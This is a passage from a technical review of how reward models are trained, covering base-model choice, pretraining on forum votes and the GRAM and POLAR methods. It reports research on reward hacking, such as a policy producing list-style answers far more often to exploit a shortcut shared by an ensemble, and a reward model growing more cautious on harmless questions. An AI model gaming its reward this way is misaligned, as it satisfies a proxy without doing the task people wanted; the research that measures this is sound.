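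These experiments show that a first stage can leave lasting effects, but they do not test whether the order of the stages caused them. The closest evidence Christian and colleagues cite is a 2023 study by Korbak and colleagues, in which building human preferences into pretraining worked better than adding them afterwards. That study tested language models, and a similar test of reward models would be valuable.

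### Reward models from different pretraining seeds

Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, training text and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

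The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 responses was best. When one model picked a response by best-of-n sampling, models from the same pretraining run scored that response higher than models from other runs did. The shared pretraining run had evidently left them with some of the same errors.

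Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models into ensembles of five, for example by averaging their scores. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy.

| Reward model used for best-of-n sampling (3 billion parameters) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run, with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
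| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so the test was repeated with a language model that had not. This second judge also favoured the ensemble from different pretraining runs for summaries, but its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for dialogue. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single models and least common with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

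Varying the pretraining seed across the ensemble did not remove errors that all its members shared. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. An ensemble lowers a response's score only when its members disagree about it, and here most of them had learned the same shortcut.

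Repeating this design with a modern model would require several expensive pretraining runs, and later evidence is mostly indirect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding about fine-tuning seeds, but it rests on a single pair of judges. In the same experiments, choosing judges from different model families did not reliably make their errors more diverse.

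*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 language models on a public leaderboard. In every pair, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. This agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. An ensemble built from the best available base models may therefore be less diverse than their different names suggest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors once a policy starts optimising.

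### Pretrained, instruction-tuned or preference-tuned

Developers usually release several checkpoints of the same model. Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for comparing them because its developers published the checkpoint from each training stage. They first fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on example answers. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starts from the same pretrained weights.

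Two groups trained reward models from all five checkpoints. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used one small preference dataset and tested on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used about 350,000 comparisons from two sources and tested on its own harder benchmark, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses.

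| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench score (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 score (Malik and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after example answers | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both groups got their worst result from the checkpoint that had only been pretrained. Malik and colleagues found the same with Qwen 2.5 7B: the pretrained version scored 68.2 and the instruction-tuned version scored 73.3. This is good evidence for starting from a model that has already learned to answer requests.

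The evidence about the later stages conflicts. Ahrabian and colleagues found that each stage after training on example answers made the reward model worse. Malik and colleagues found almost no difference, and their ranking of the checkpoints depended on the preference data. Of the three Tulu checkpoints, the one taken after training on example answers did best by 0.7 to 1.5 points with either of their two datasets alone, but came last by 0.5 points with both. These are the best scores from several runs, and Malik and colleagues tried more settings on that checkpoint than on the others, which may have raised its scores. Tulu's DPO stage had also used one of the two datasets, so reward models that started from the later checkpoints were trained partly on comparisons already used to train their base model.

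Published recipes mostly start from a model fine-tuned on example answers, as Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) chose its two base models because they could follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. That makes sense for studying what a model learns from a preference dataset, since earlier preference training could make that harder to determine. The published comparisons don't settle whether training the starting model further would make the reward model more accurate.

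The choice of model family can matter as much as the choice of checkpoint. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models and found that, among models of similar size, the best base model beat the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, by 3% to 14%. Some of a base model's abilities also seem to carry over directly to the reward model. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics, while one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 69.9.

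### Whether the reward model suits the policy

The base model that produces the highest-scoring reward model on a benchmark may still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, the Tulu 3 checkpoint fine-tuned on example answers, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of language-model benchmarks. Nine ordinary reward models from the Tulu line had accuracies from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, and all raised the policy's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were more accurate, at 69.4 to 72.9, but raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

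With the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, two Tulu-based reward models took the policy to 59.5 and 60.3, and a Llama Instruct-based one took it to 56.4. Tulu and Llama Instruct also share the same pretrained weights, so this gap must have arisen when the two models learned to follow instructions. Part of it could come from the scale of the reward scores, which acts like a change in the KL penalty, but Malik and colleagues tried one weaker penalty and still saw the gap.

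Best-of-n sampling reversed the result. When the reward models chose among 16 responses from the same Tulu checkpoint, the Llama-based ones had the highest averages (54.7 to 56.4). Benchmark accuracy is therefore a more reliable guide for a developer who only wants to select responses than for one who plans to train a policy. Only three reward models in this comparison came from outside the Tulu line, and all three had the same base model, so the size of the penalty for a mismatch is uncertain.

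*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against the same public reward models, with three runs for each combination. The reward model that produced the highest true reward varied with the starting policy.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models score text from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. This bias should matter little during reinforcement learning, because every response comes from the same policy and a constant bonus cancels out. But it could distort comparisons between responses from different models, for example when a developer uses the scores to filter training data.

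### Checks before fixing the base model

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of base model with little effort. Ahrabian and colleagues found that many of them correlate strongly with reward model accuracy but are poor at identifying the best base models. A formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters improved the overlap with the true top five to ten models by 18% on average. They measured this on the same 40 models they used to fit the formula, so it would probably do less well on new ones, but it is good enough for drawing up a shortlist.

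A developer should find out whether each candidate model's earlier training already used the preference data or the test prompts. It is also worth writing questions where the choice of values matters for the product and comparing the probabilities each candidate gives to acceptable answers. This comparison needs no training, and repeating it on the finished reward model shows which of the original model's value preferences remain.

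The next step is to pilot the candidates on the developer's own comparisons, with a separate learning-rate search and several seeds for each. If the reward model will train a policy, the pilot should include a short reinforcement learning run with that policy, and an independent judge should evaluate the results. The pilot should also include a candidate from the policy's own model family, even if others have higher benchmark scores.

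When comparing training schedules, the base model should stay fixed. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter checkpoints that Malik and colleagues tested, the best and worst differed by 8.4 points, so even a small change of checkpoint could hide a schedule's effect or be mistaken for one. Repeating the comparison on a second base model would show whether the same schedule performs better there too.

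## Pretraining on votes from public forums

After choosing a base model, a developer can train it next on curated comparisons or on a much larger set of cheap ones. The cheap ones come mainly from internet forums, where a post resembles a prompt and the replies resemble responses. Readers have already voted on the replies, so nobody has to pay labellers. The two main studies found that preference pretraining on these votes improves reward models, mostly when curated data for the later fine-tuning are scarce. Neither study separated the effect of training on the votes first from the effect of including them in training.

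### Turning votes into comparisons

The usual method takes two replies to the same post and marks the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. Many posts can't be used this way. *WorldPM* (Wang et al.), the larger of the two studies, found that most StackExchange posts have only one reply and that many replies have no votes.

Votes also depend on factors other than quality. For example, an early reply has more time to collect them. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit communities, accounts for this by comparing posting times. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it was posted after the other one and still got a higher score.

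Questions with many answers can also dominate the data, because a question with ten answers has 45 possible pairs while one with two answers has a single pair. Wang and colleagues sampled two answers at random from each post. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) instead uses every pair of StackExchange answers with different scores, but weights the responses so that each prompt counts equally. It also splits the prompts into training and test sets before forming pairs, so that answers to the same question don't appear in both.

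In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) scored each StackExchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. They compared only answers with different scores. Unaccepted answers with 5 to 10 upvotes all score 3, so a lead of a few votes often doesn't count. Wang and colleagues treated acceptance as one extra upvote and used any difference in votes.

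### The first experiments

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this stage to help reward models learn more from small sets of human judgements. They built 5.8 million training comparisons from StackExchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia comparisons came from edits rather than votes. When an editor reverted suspected vandalism, they counted the restored text as better than the vandalised text.

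They trained language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters for one pass over each source, or over a mix of all three, and then fine-tuned them on seven smaller datasets. One dataset contained the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, one tested whether a model could pick the most sensible continuation of an event, and five tested moral judgement. With only 500 fine-tuning comparisons, pretraining on the mix clearly raised average accuracy in models with more than about 1 billion parameters, but it did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still gained, but less.

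The form of the comparisons also affected accuracy. In what Askell and colleagues call the ranked form, the better text has to outscore the worse one, as in ordinary reward model training. In the binary form, they turned each pair into two comparisons, one for each text. The better text has to score higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and the worse text has to score higher with "bad". The model learns to sort texts into two classes without directly comparing different texts. Binary pretraining gave about 5 points higher accuracy than ranked pretraining after 500 fine-tuning comparisons, and about 2 points higher after 5,000.

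Their explanation is that ranked pretraining teaches a detailed order that fine-tuning may then have to undo. To test this, they made up 676 symbols and ranked them at random. Models first learned a version of the ranking scrambled by 10 to 640 swaps, and then the correct one. With more swaps, the models needed more examples in the second stage, and past a certain number they did worse than a model with no first stage. A first stage that taught only which half of the ranking each symbol belonged to worked about as well as a moderately scrambled one. Binary pretraining is therefore a compromise for developers who don't know how closely forum preferences match the ones they want.

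Askell and colleagues also found that pretraining on Reddit with the preference loss alone beat the baseline when there were few fine-tuning comparisons but did worse when there were many. They got consistent gains by adding a language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict the words of the better text. The language-modelling loss alone did about as well as skipping the stage, so the gains did not come just from training on more forum text. They suspect that the preference loss alone favours trivial features such as length, and that predicting text forces the model to use more substantial ones.

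They fine-tuned at a tenth of the learning rate used for preference pretraining. In the two-feature example, a similar drop made the first stage's influence last longer, so part of the benefit they measured may depend on the lower rate.

Askell and colleagues provide less evidence on robustness and calibration. Combining a summary model pretrained on Reddit with one pretrained on StackExchange raised accuracy by only about 0.5 points, and they did not train a policy against the pair. After StackExchange pretraining and fine-tuning on summaries, all but the smallest models were well calibrated on summaries from the same dataset. They did not plot calibration for models fine-tuned without the pretraining on votes, so the good calibration can't be attributed to that stage.

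### Choosing a forum

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how the benefits grow with the number of votes. To choose a source of votes, they first trained a separate Qwen2.5 7B model on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums. The table gives each model's accuracy on two public benchmarks, on votes by users of the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, and on questions with checkable answers.

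| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot Arena votes | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Quora, filtered | 85.4 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 62.9 |

Training on StackExchange gave better results on every test than training on either of the other two unfiltered forums. The subject of the questions seemed to matter little, since a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site scored 83.3 on RewardBench.

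The last row suggests that the choice of forum matters less after filtering. Wang and colleagues removed the Quora comparisons where an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the voters, and pretraining on the rest worked about as well as pretraining on StackExchange. The same filter raised StackExchange's RewardBench score only from 84.4 to 84.9. Quora's weakness therefore seems to come more from its votes than from its answers.

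A filter of this kind also selects for the preferences of the reward model it uses. Wang and colleagues trained models only on comparisons that the filter would have removed. These models scored between 16% and 20% on RewardBench, far below chance, so they usually preferred the response that the benchmark marks as worse. Wang and colleagues regard the removed votes as real human preferences and argue for keeping them. The experiment shows only that the filter and the benchmarks favor similar responses, so it can't settle whether those votes should be kept.

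### Fifteen million comparisons

For the main runs, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange comparisons. Each model saw every comparison once. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on three groups of tests.

The adversarial tests contain responses that look good but have factual errors, miss the question or leave something out. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more votes at every model size.

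Results on the six objective tests, which cover coding, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on harder tests such as GPQA, a set of science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

On the subjective tests, which use judgements by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4, more votes did not lower the loss for any model. Wang and colleagues think style is part of the reason, because the models came to rely less on length and formatting while some judges continued to reward both. Adjusting for style made the largest model look better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more votes still brought no improvement. Overconfidence alone can also raise the loss, even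 if the model ranks responses no less accurately.

The models became better at handling harmful requests, but late in training their loss rose on harmless questions that look harmful, such as questions about weapons in a game. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing caution.

After about 12.6 million comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly while its gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. The drop happened in a single run, so it is weak evidence that developers need that many comparisons.

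### What remains after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three curated datasets and compared them with Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on the same datasets without pretraining on votes. OffsetBias, one of the adversarial tests, pairs good responses with polished ones that are wrong or off-topic. The table gives OffsetBias accuracy without and with pretraining on votes, and the average gain in percentage points over all 18 reward model tests.

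| Curated dataset | 7B, OffsetBias | 7B, average gain | 72B, OffsetBias | 72B, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 comparisons) | 78.87 → 86.60 | 2.6 | 83.14 → 89.76 | 3.3 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 81.68 → 82.94 | 1.2 | 87.29 → 88.05 | 1.4 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 83.43 → 85.69 | 1.3 | 87.89 → 87.47 | 0.3 |

Pretraining on votes helped most with the smallest dataset, as in the experiments by Askell and colleagues. With 800,000 curated comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing on average and did worse on 7 of the 18 tests. The three datasets also differ in their prompts and judges, so size may not fully explain the pattern.

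Part of the decline looks like forgetting. The vote-trained model scored about 90% on OffsetBias before fine-tuning on RLHFlow and 87.47% afterward, close to the 87.89% of the model trained without the votes. Some benefits lasted longer. On one mathematics test, the vote-trained model still led by 3.7 points (83.0 against 79.4) after all 800,000 comparisons.

These figures understate how much the votes change the raw scores that a policy receives in training. Wang and colleagues adjusted the figures for style by fitting a small regression to the test labels, with each margin and the differences in length and formatting as inputs. Without the adjustment, pretraining on the votes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OffsetBias from 63.8% to 82.4% with HelpSteer2, and from 73.5% to 80.5% with RLHFlow. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy with RLHFlow still fell slightly, from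 83.2% to 81.9%.

A large number of votes did not fully replace curated data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on 800,000 curated comparisons beat one of the same size trained on 15 million votes and HelpSteer2 in all three subjective tests and seven of the eight objective ones. The model trained on votes and HelpSteer2 did better in all four safety tests and two of the three adversarial ones, and tied in the third. A developer with a few thousand careful judgements can therefore expect forum votes to help more with spotting flawed answers than with matching users' tastes.

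There is some evidence that the benefit carries over to policies. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, one of them starting from the vote-trained weights, and used each to train the language model QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the vote-pretrained reward model scored higher on all eight benchmarks. The lead was 7.9 points on an internal coding test and 2.1 on the chat benchmark Arena Hard, but only 0.1 on AlpacaEval. They reported only final scores, so we can't tell from these results whether the votes delay overoptimisation.

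Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used the 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback to train four other policies. This training raised the policies' average scores over 20 benchmarks by 2.3 to 4.0 points. Each policy scored 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than it did with the best of four conventional reward models. The conventional models had only 7 to 27 billion parameters, so size could explain the difference.

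### Order or amount

In the HelpSteer2 experiment, the vote-trained model was trained on about 2,000 times as many comparisons as the model it was compared with. In the RLHFlow experiment, it was trained on about 20 times as many. The extra data alone could therefore explain the gains. Wang and colleagues ran side experiments on vote gaps, topics, batch sizes, learning rates and filters. But neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a model trained on a mix of votes and curated comparisons, or one trained on the votes last. The results therefore support using forum votes but don't show that training should start with them.

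The missing control is difficult to design because shuffling HelpSteer2 into the 15 million votes would dilute it. A batch of 10,000 would contain only about five curated comparisons, or nine if each appeared twice. In staged training, two passes over HelpSteer2 produce about 110 updates based only on its comparisons. A plain mixture would therefore change how much the curated data influences the model as well as when the model sees it. A fairer test would include mixtures that give the curated comparisons more weight.

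Some developers have mixed the two kinds of data. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta started training its Llama 2 reward models on public datasets while it was still collecting its own comparisons. It later trained them on a mixture of its own data and public data, including Stanford Human Preferences and StackExchange. The paper does not compare this approach with staged training.

The closest experiment uses votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, instead of a forum. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on a large pool of comparisons and learned a weight for each one. They computed how the model's loss on a small, trusted target set would change if each training comparison counted slightly more, adjusted the weights and trained again. With 155,000 Arena votes and a target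 set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons, this lowered the loss on held-out target data from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gives every comparison even odds has a loss of 0.693, so the reward model had learned very little about this domain from the unweighted votes.

Driss and colleagues also compared their method with a baseline they describe as training on the general pool first and the target comparisons second. Using 250 target comparisons to learn the weights and training on the rest gave a lower held-out loss than training directly on all of them, however many were available. This suggests that deciding which votes to trust may matter more than training on them first. Weighting takes more computation than an ordinary run, but weights learned on the small model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

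Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The unweighted mixture did no better than the human data alone, but the mixture with learned weights did best. So Weller and colleagues' rule, that mixing works better when the target dataset is the smaller one, may fail when the larger dataset has worse labels.

Driss and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a small final stage may not repair a flawed first one. In their linear example, the labels in the large dataset are slightly wrong for half the inputs, and the clean target set has fewer examples than the model has features. Training on the large dataset teaches the model to use irrelevant features, and fine-tuning on the target set can't correct all of them, however large the first dataset is. The length weight in the two-feature example survived for the same reason. Choosing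 the right subset of the large dataset removes the error in the limit, but the proof assumes the developer can find the best possible subset, which real methods only approximate.

### Practical choices

Developers may not need to run this stage themselves, because Qwen has released a vote-trained model, *WorldPM-72B*, along with three fine-tuned versions. The model card recommends fine-tuning the vote-trained model for each task. A developer can fine-tune both it and the original Qwen2.5 72B on the same comparisons to measure what the votes add, but this won't show whether it matters that training on votes comes first.

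StackExchange is the safest source for a new run. If another forum's conversations are closer to the developer's task, a pilot with several hundred thousand comparisons from each source would show whether the closer match makes up for noisier votes. Filtering is worth testing on the noisier forum, though the filter has its own biases.

A minimum vote gap is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on comparisons with different gaps and concluded that the gap doesn't matter, but their scores differed between gaps. Gaps of one or two votes gave a RewardBench score of 79.9, compared with 84.2 to 85.5 for larger gaps. On RM-Bench the order reversed, with 75.2 for the smallest gaps and 71.1 for gaps of 11 or more. A strict threshold also discards a lot of data, since most StackExchange replies have fewer than 10 upvotes. *LLUMI* (2026), which used Reddit votes to train a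 model that writes supportive replies, required a gap of at least 15 and took its preferred replies from the top 2% of comments. Its preference dataset had only 4,390 pairs, even with some machine-written replies added. Such a strict rule suits a small, selective stage better than large-scale pretraining.

The two main studies conflict on the training objective. Wang and colleagues say they follow the binary approach of Askell and colleagues, but they compare two different answers, which Askell and colleagues called the ranked approach. They also saw gains from using the preference loss alone, which had transferred poorly in the earlier study. Their newer base models, larger batches or additional data might explain the difference, but neither study tests this. A pilot could easily include a variant that adds the language-modelling loss.

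Wang and colleagues recommend large batches because accuracy kept improving as they raised the batch size from 2,500 to 40,000. Every run had 256 steps, so the run with the largest batches also used 16 times as many comparisons as the run with the smallest. With a fixed pool of votes, larger batches mean fewer updates, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would still improve accuracy. The main runs used batches of 10,000. Learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-5 gave similar results.

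The best time to stop depends on what the reward model is for. Wang and colleagues used checkpoints from the 72-billion-parameter run to select the best of 256 responses. AlpacaEval scores peaked after only 0.6 million comparisons, while scores on Arena Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, improved until 10 million. When they fine-tuned checkpoints taken at 5, 10 and 15 million, the 5-million checkpoint provided most of the benefit, and only results on the objective tests improved consistently after that. Developers should therefore save checkpoints throughout the stage, fine-tune several on the curated data and choose between them using the tests most relevant to the product. The loss on held-out votes is a poor guide because it can keep falling after the finished reward model has stopped improving.

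## Pretraining on responses without preference labels

People vote only on questions asked in public, but language models can respond to almost any prompt. A developer can therefore collect many responses cheaply and save the preference labels for a later stage. The two main versions of this idea are GRAM, which first learns to write pairs of responses, and POLAR, which first learns to tell whether the same language model wrote two responses. In both, the first stage improved policies trained against the finished reward model. It also made GRAM more accurate on fixed comparisons, but most of POLAR's advantage on those comparisons comes from seeing a reference answer.

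### Writing two responses before judging them

In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary language-model training doesn't teach a model enough about how responses relate to a prompt. In their first stage, the model reads a prompt x and learns to write two responses, yₐ and y_b, one after the other. The loss is

L₁ = −log π(yₐ, y_b | x) = −log π(yₐ | x) − log π(y_b | x, yₐ)

where π is the probability the model assigns to the text. The first term is the usual loss for training on example answers. The second trains the model to write another response with the first one in view, which could teach it how answers to the same prompt differ. Neither term depends on which response is better, so the pair can appear in either order.

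The second stage uses preference labels and the usual loss for a generative reward model. If c is the instruction to compare the responses and the first one is better, the loss is

L₂ = −log π(A | c, x, yₐ, y_b)

Wang and colleagues also use label smoothing in this stage.

They trained models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, with one pass per stage. The first stage used the same collection with the labels hidden, so GRAM's training data contained no more text than the baselines', but GRAM got an extra pass at twice the second stage's learning rate. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter models' accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons and two out-of-distribution tests. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

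| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar, with an added loss for predicting response text | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Generative, with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The model in the second row is the closest thing in the study to a mixture control, because it learned to predict text and preferences at the same time. Adding the text-prediction loss raised the 8-billion-parameter scalar model's RewardBench score by 3.3 points but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's by 1.6. The comparison doesn't include a generative model trained on both objectives at once, so GRAM's results don't show that a model has to learn to write responses before it learns preferences.

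### What the first stage adds to GRAM

Label smoothing explains only part of GRAM's lead. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues tested each ingredient with and without the other and got these RewardBench scores:

| | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first stage | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| With the first stage | 82.1 | 83.6 |

The first stage adds 3.3 or 3.4 points and smoothing adds 1.4 or 1.5, so the two effects are almost independent. About 70% of the total gain comes from the first stage.

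Another ablation helps explain why. Removing the whole first stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, while removing only the loss on the second response lowered it by 1.9. Without that loss, the first stage is ordinary training on example answers, so about half of the benefit may come from extra training in writing responses, which doesn't require pairs. This version also trained on about half as much response text, so pairing may contribute even less than 1.9 points.

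The source of the responses matters too. Wang and colleagues ran the first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs and then fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

| Pairs used in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
| General, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Training first on data with no summaries provided 10.9 points of the 18.2-point gain. The model without a first stage did little better than chance, so 5,000 labels may not have been enough to teach it to compare two responses at all. If so, the first stage would help less when labels are plentiful. Matching the domain added the other 7.3 points, which is a good reason to collect responses to the prompts the reward model will be used on.

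Wang and colleagues also report that GRAM reached 75.6% with only 3,000 summary labels, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. But this version had already been through both stages of GRAM training on Unified-Feedback, which contains summarisation comparisons, so it had probably learned from many other labelled summaries.

### GRAM under optimisation

To test robustness, Wang and colleagues drew up to 244 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used each reward model to select the best one. A gold reward model, trained on different preference data, then scored the selected responses. The baselines' gold scores fell once the KL divergence passed about 3 (equivalent to selecting from roughly 54 responses), while GRAM's gold scores did not fall over the range tested.

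Reinforcement learning produced a larger difference. The baselines' gold scores started to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose, whereas both scores rose for GRAM. The gold model started from the same Llama model as the 8-billion-parameter reward models, so it may have missed errors they all shared. Missed errors would affect the baselines' scores too, so they are more likely to hide some overoptimisation than to explain GRAM's lead.

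GPT-4 also judged the trained policies on AlpacaEval2. The win rates below include a correction for response length.

| Reward model used to train the policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3.1% |
| Generative | 5.8% |
| Generative, with label smoothing | 7.9% |
| GRAM | 11.1% |

Smoothing alone accounts for 2.1 points of GRAM's 5.3-point lead over the plain generative model, and the first stage accounts for most of the rest. This result is better evidence of robustness than a benchmark score, but the runs don't test whether the same amount of ordinary training on example answers would have helped as much.

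### Recognising who wrote a response

Any two policies define the reward that would turn the first into the second, a result used earlier to compare Gemma and Llama. From this, Dou and colleagues concluded that a model could first learn to measure how similar any two policies are, and that the target policy could be chosen later.

Their method, POLAR, uses a scorer r that reads a prompt p, a reference response and a candidate response. For each pretraining example, one policy writes a₁ and a₂, and a different policy writes b. The loss is

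L₁ = −log sigmoid(r(p, a₁, a₂) − r(p, a₁, b))

Minimising this loss teaches the scorer to prefer the candidate written by the same policy as the reference. Dou and colleagues choose the policies at random, so no policy is treated as better in general. The scorer has to use the reference because nothing else in the example determines whether a₂ or b should score higher.

The pool contained 184 policies: 53 pretrained models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints from a single training run. They generated 3.6 trillion tokens, about 99% of which were continuations of passages from a pretraining corpus rather than answers to instructions. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter scorer took about 160,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning it took eight GPU-hours.

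For fine-tuning, people ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts from best (t₁) to worst (t₃). The best response becomes the reference, and the scorer learns to rate the second-best above the worst:

L₂ = −log sigmoid(r(p, t₁, t₂) − r(p, t₁, t₃))

The loss has the same form as before but uses human rankings instead of authorship. Reinforcement learning then requires a reference for every prompt. Dou and colleagues collected 1.25 million references from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models.

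### What the reference adds to POLAR

In the main accuracy test, POLAR receives the best of three responses as a reference and must rank the second-best above the worst. It scored 81.0% on science and engineering (STEM) questions, compared with 54.8% for the strongest competing reward model, which had never learned to use a reference. Adding the reference to the competitors' prompts usually lowered their accuracy, although one model rose from 52.4% to 60.7% on STEM.

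The paper's own ablation is a fairer test because it uses the same base model and human rankings throughout. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter scorers, including the average score across 20 benchmarks for a policy trained against each one. The policy averaged 56.5 before this training.

| Scorer | STEM accuracy | Average accuracy | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, no authorship pretraining | 54.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 |
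| Reference only | 77.4 | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference and authorship pretraining | 81.0 | 76.3 | 63.2 |

The reference accounts for 22.6 of the 26.2 points gained on STEM, and pretraining accounts for the other 3.6. Judging by its percentages, the category probably has 84 questions, which would make 3.6 points only three questions. Pretraining made no real difference to average accuracy. Even an OpenAI embedding model, which only measures how similar the candidate is to the reference, scored 72.9% on STEM.

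Pretraining mattered more in reinforcement learning. It raised the policy's average score by 2.4 points with the 7-billion-parameter reward model and by 3.2 with a 1.8-billion-parameter one. As in other cases, accuracy on fixed comparisons did not show which reward model would train the better policy. With the larger reward model, the gain was 6.2 points on general chat tasks and 5.0 on instruction following, but at most 1.4 on coding, reasoning, mathematics or knowledge. On AlpacaEval, the policy's score rose from 57.9 to 68.7.

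This pattern has two plausible explanations. Pretraining may have taught the scorer to recognise good answers to open-ended questions, where correctness is hard to check. It may also have made the scorer better at recognising the style of the leading chat models that wrote the references. The language models that judge chat benchmarks may favour that style. Imitating the references can't explain the whole gain, because fine-tuning the policy directly on them left its average at 56.4.

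Across four policies, POLAR's pretrained 7-billion-parameter scorer gave averages 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than the much larger reward model pretrained on StackExchange votes. POLAR also had the references and different human rankings, so the result doesn't show that authorship is a better first stage than votes.

Dou and colleagues ran the ablation on one policy and reported only final scores, so we don't know whether pretraining delays overoptimisation. The ablation also lacks two useful controls. One would replace authorship pretraining with ordinary language-model training on the same 3.6 trillion tokens, and the other would mix the authorship examples with the human rankings in one stage.

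### Does authorship become a shortcut?

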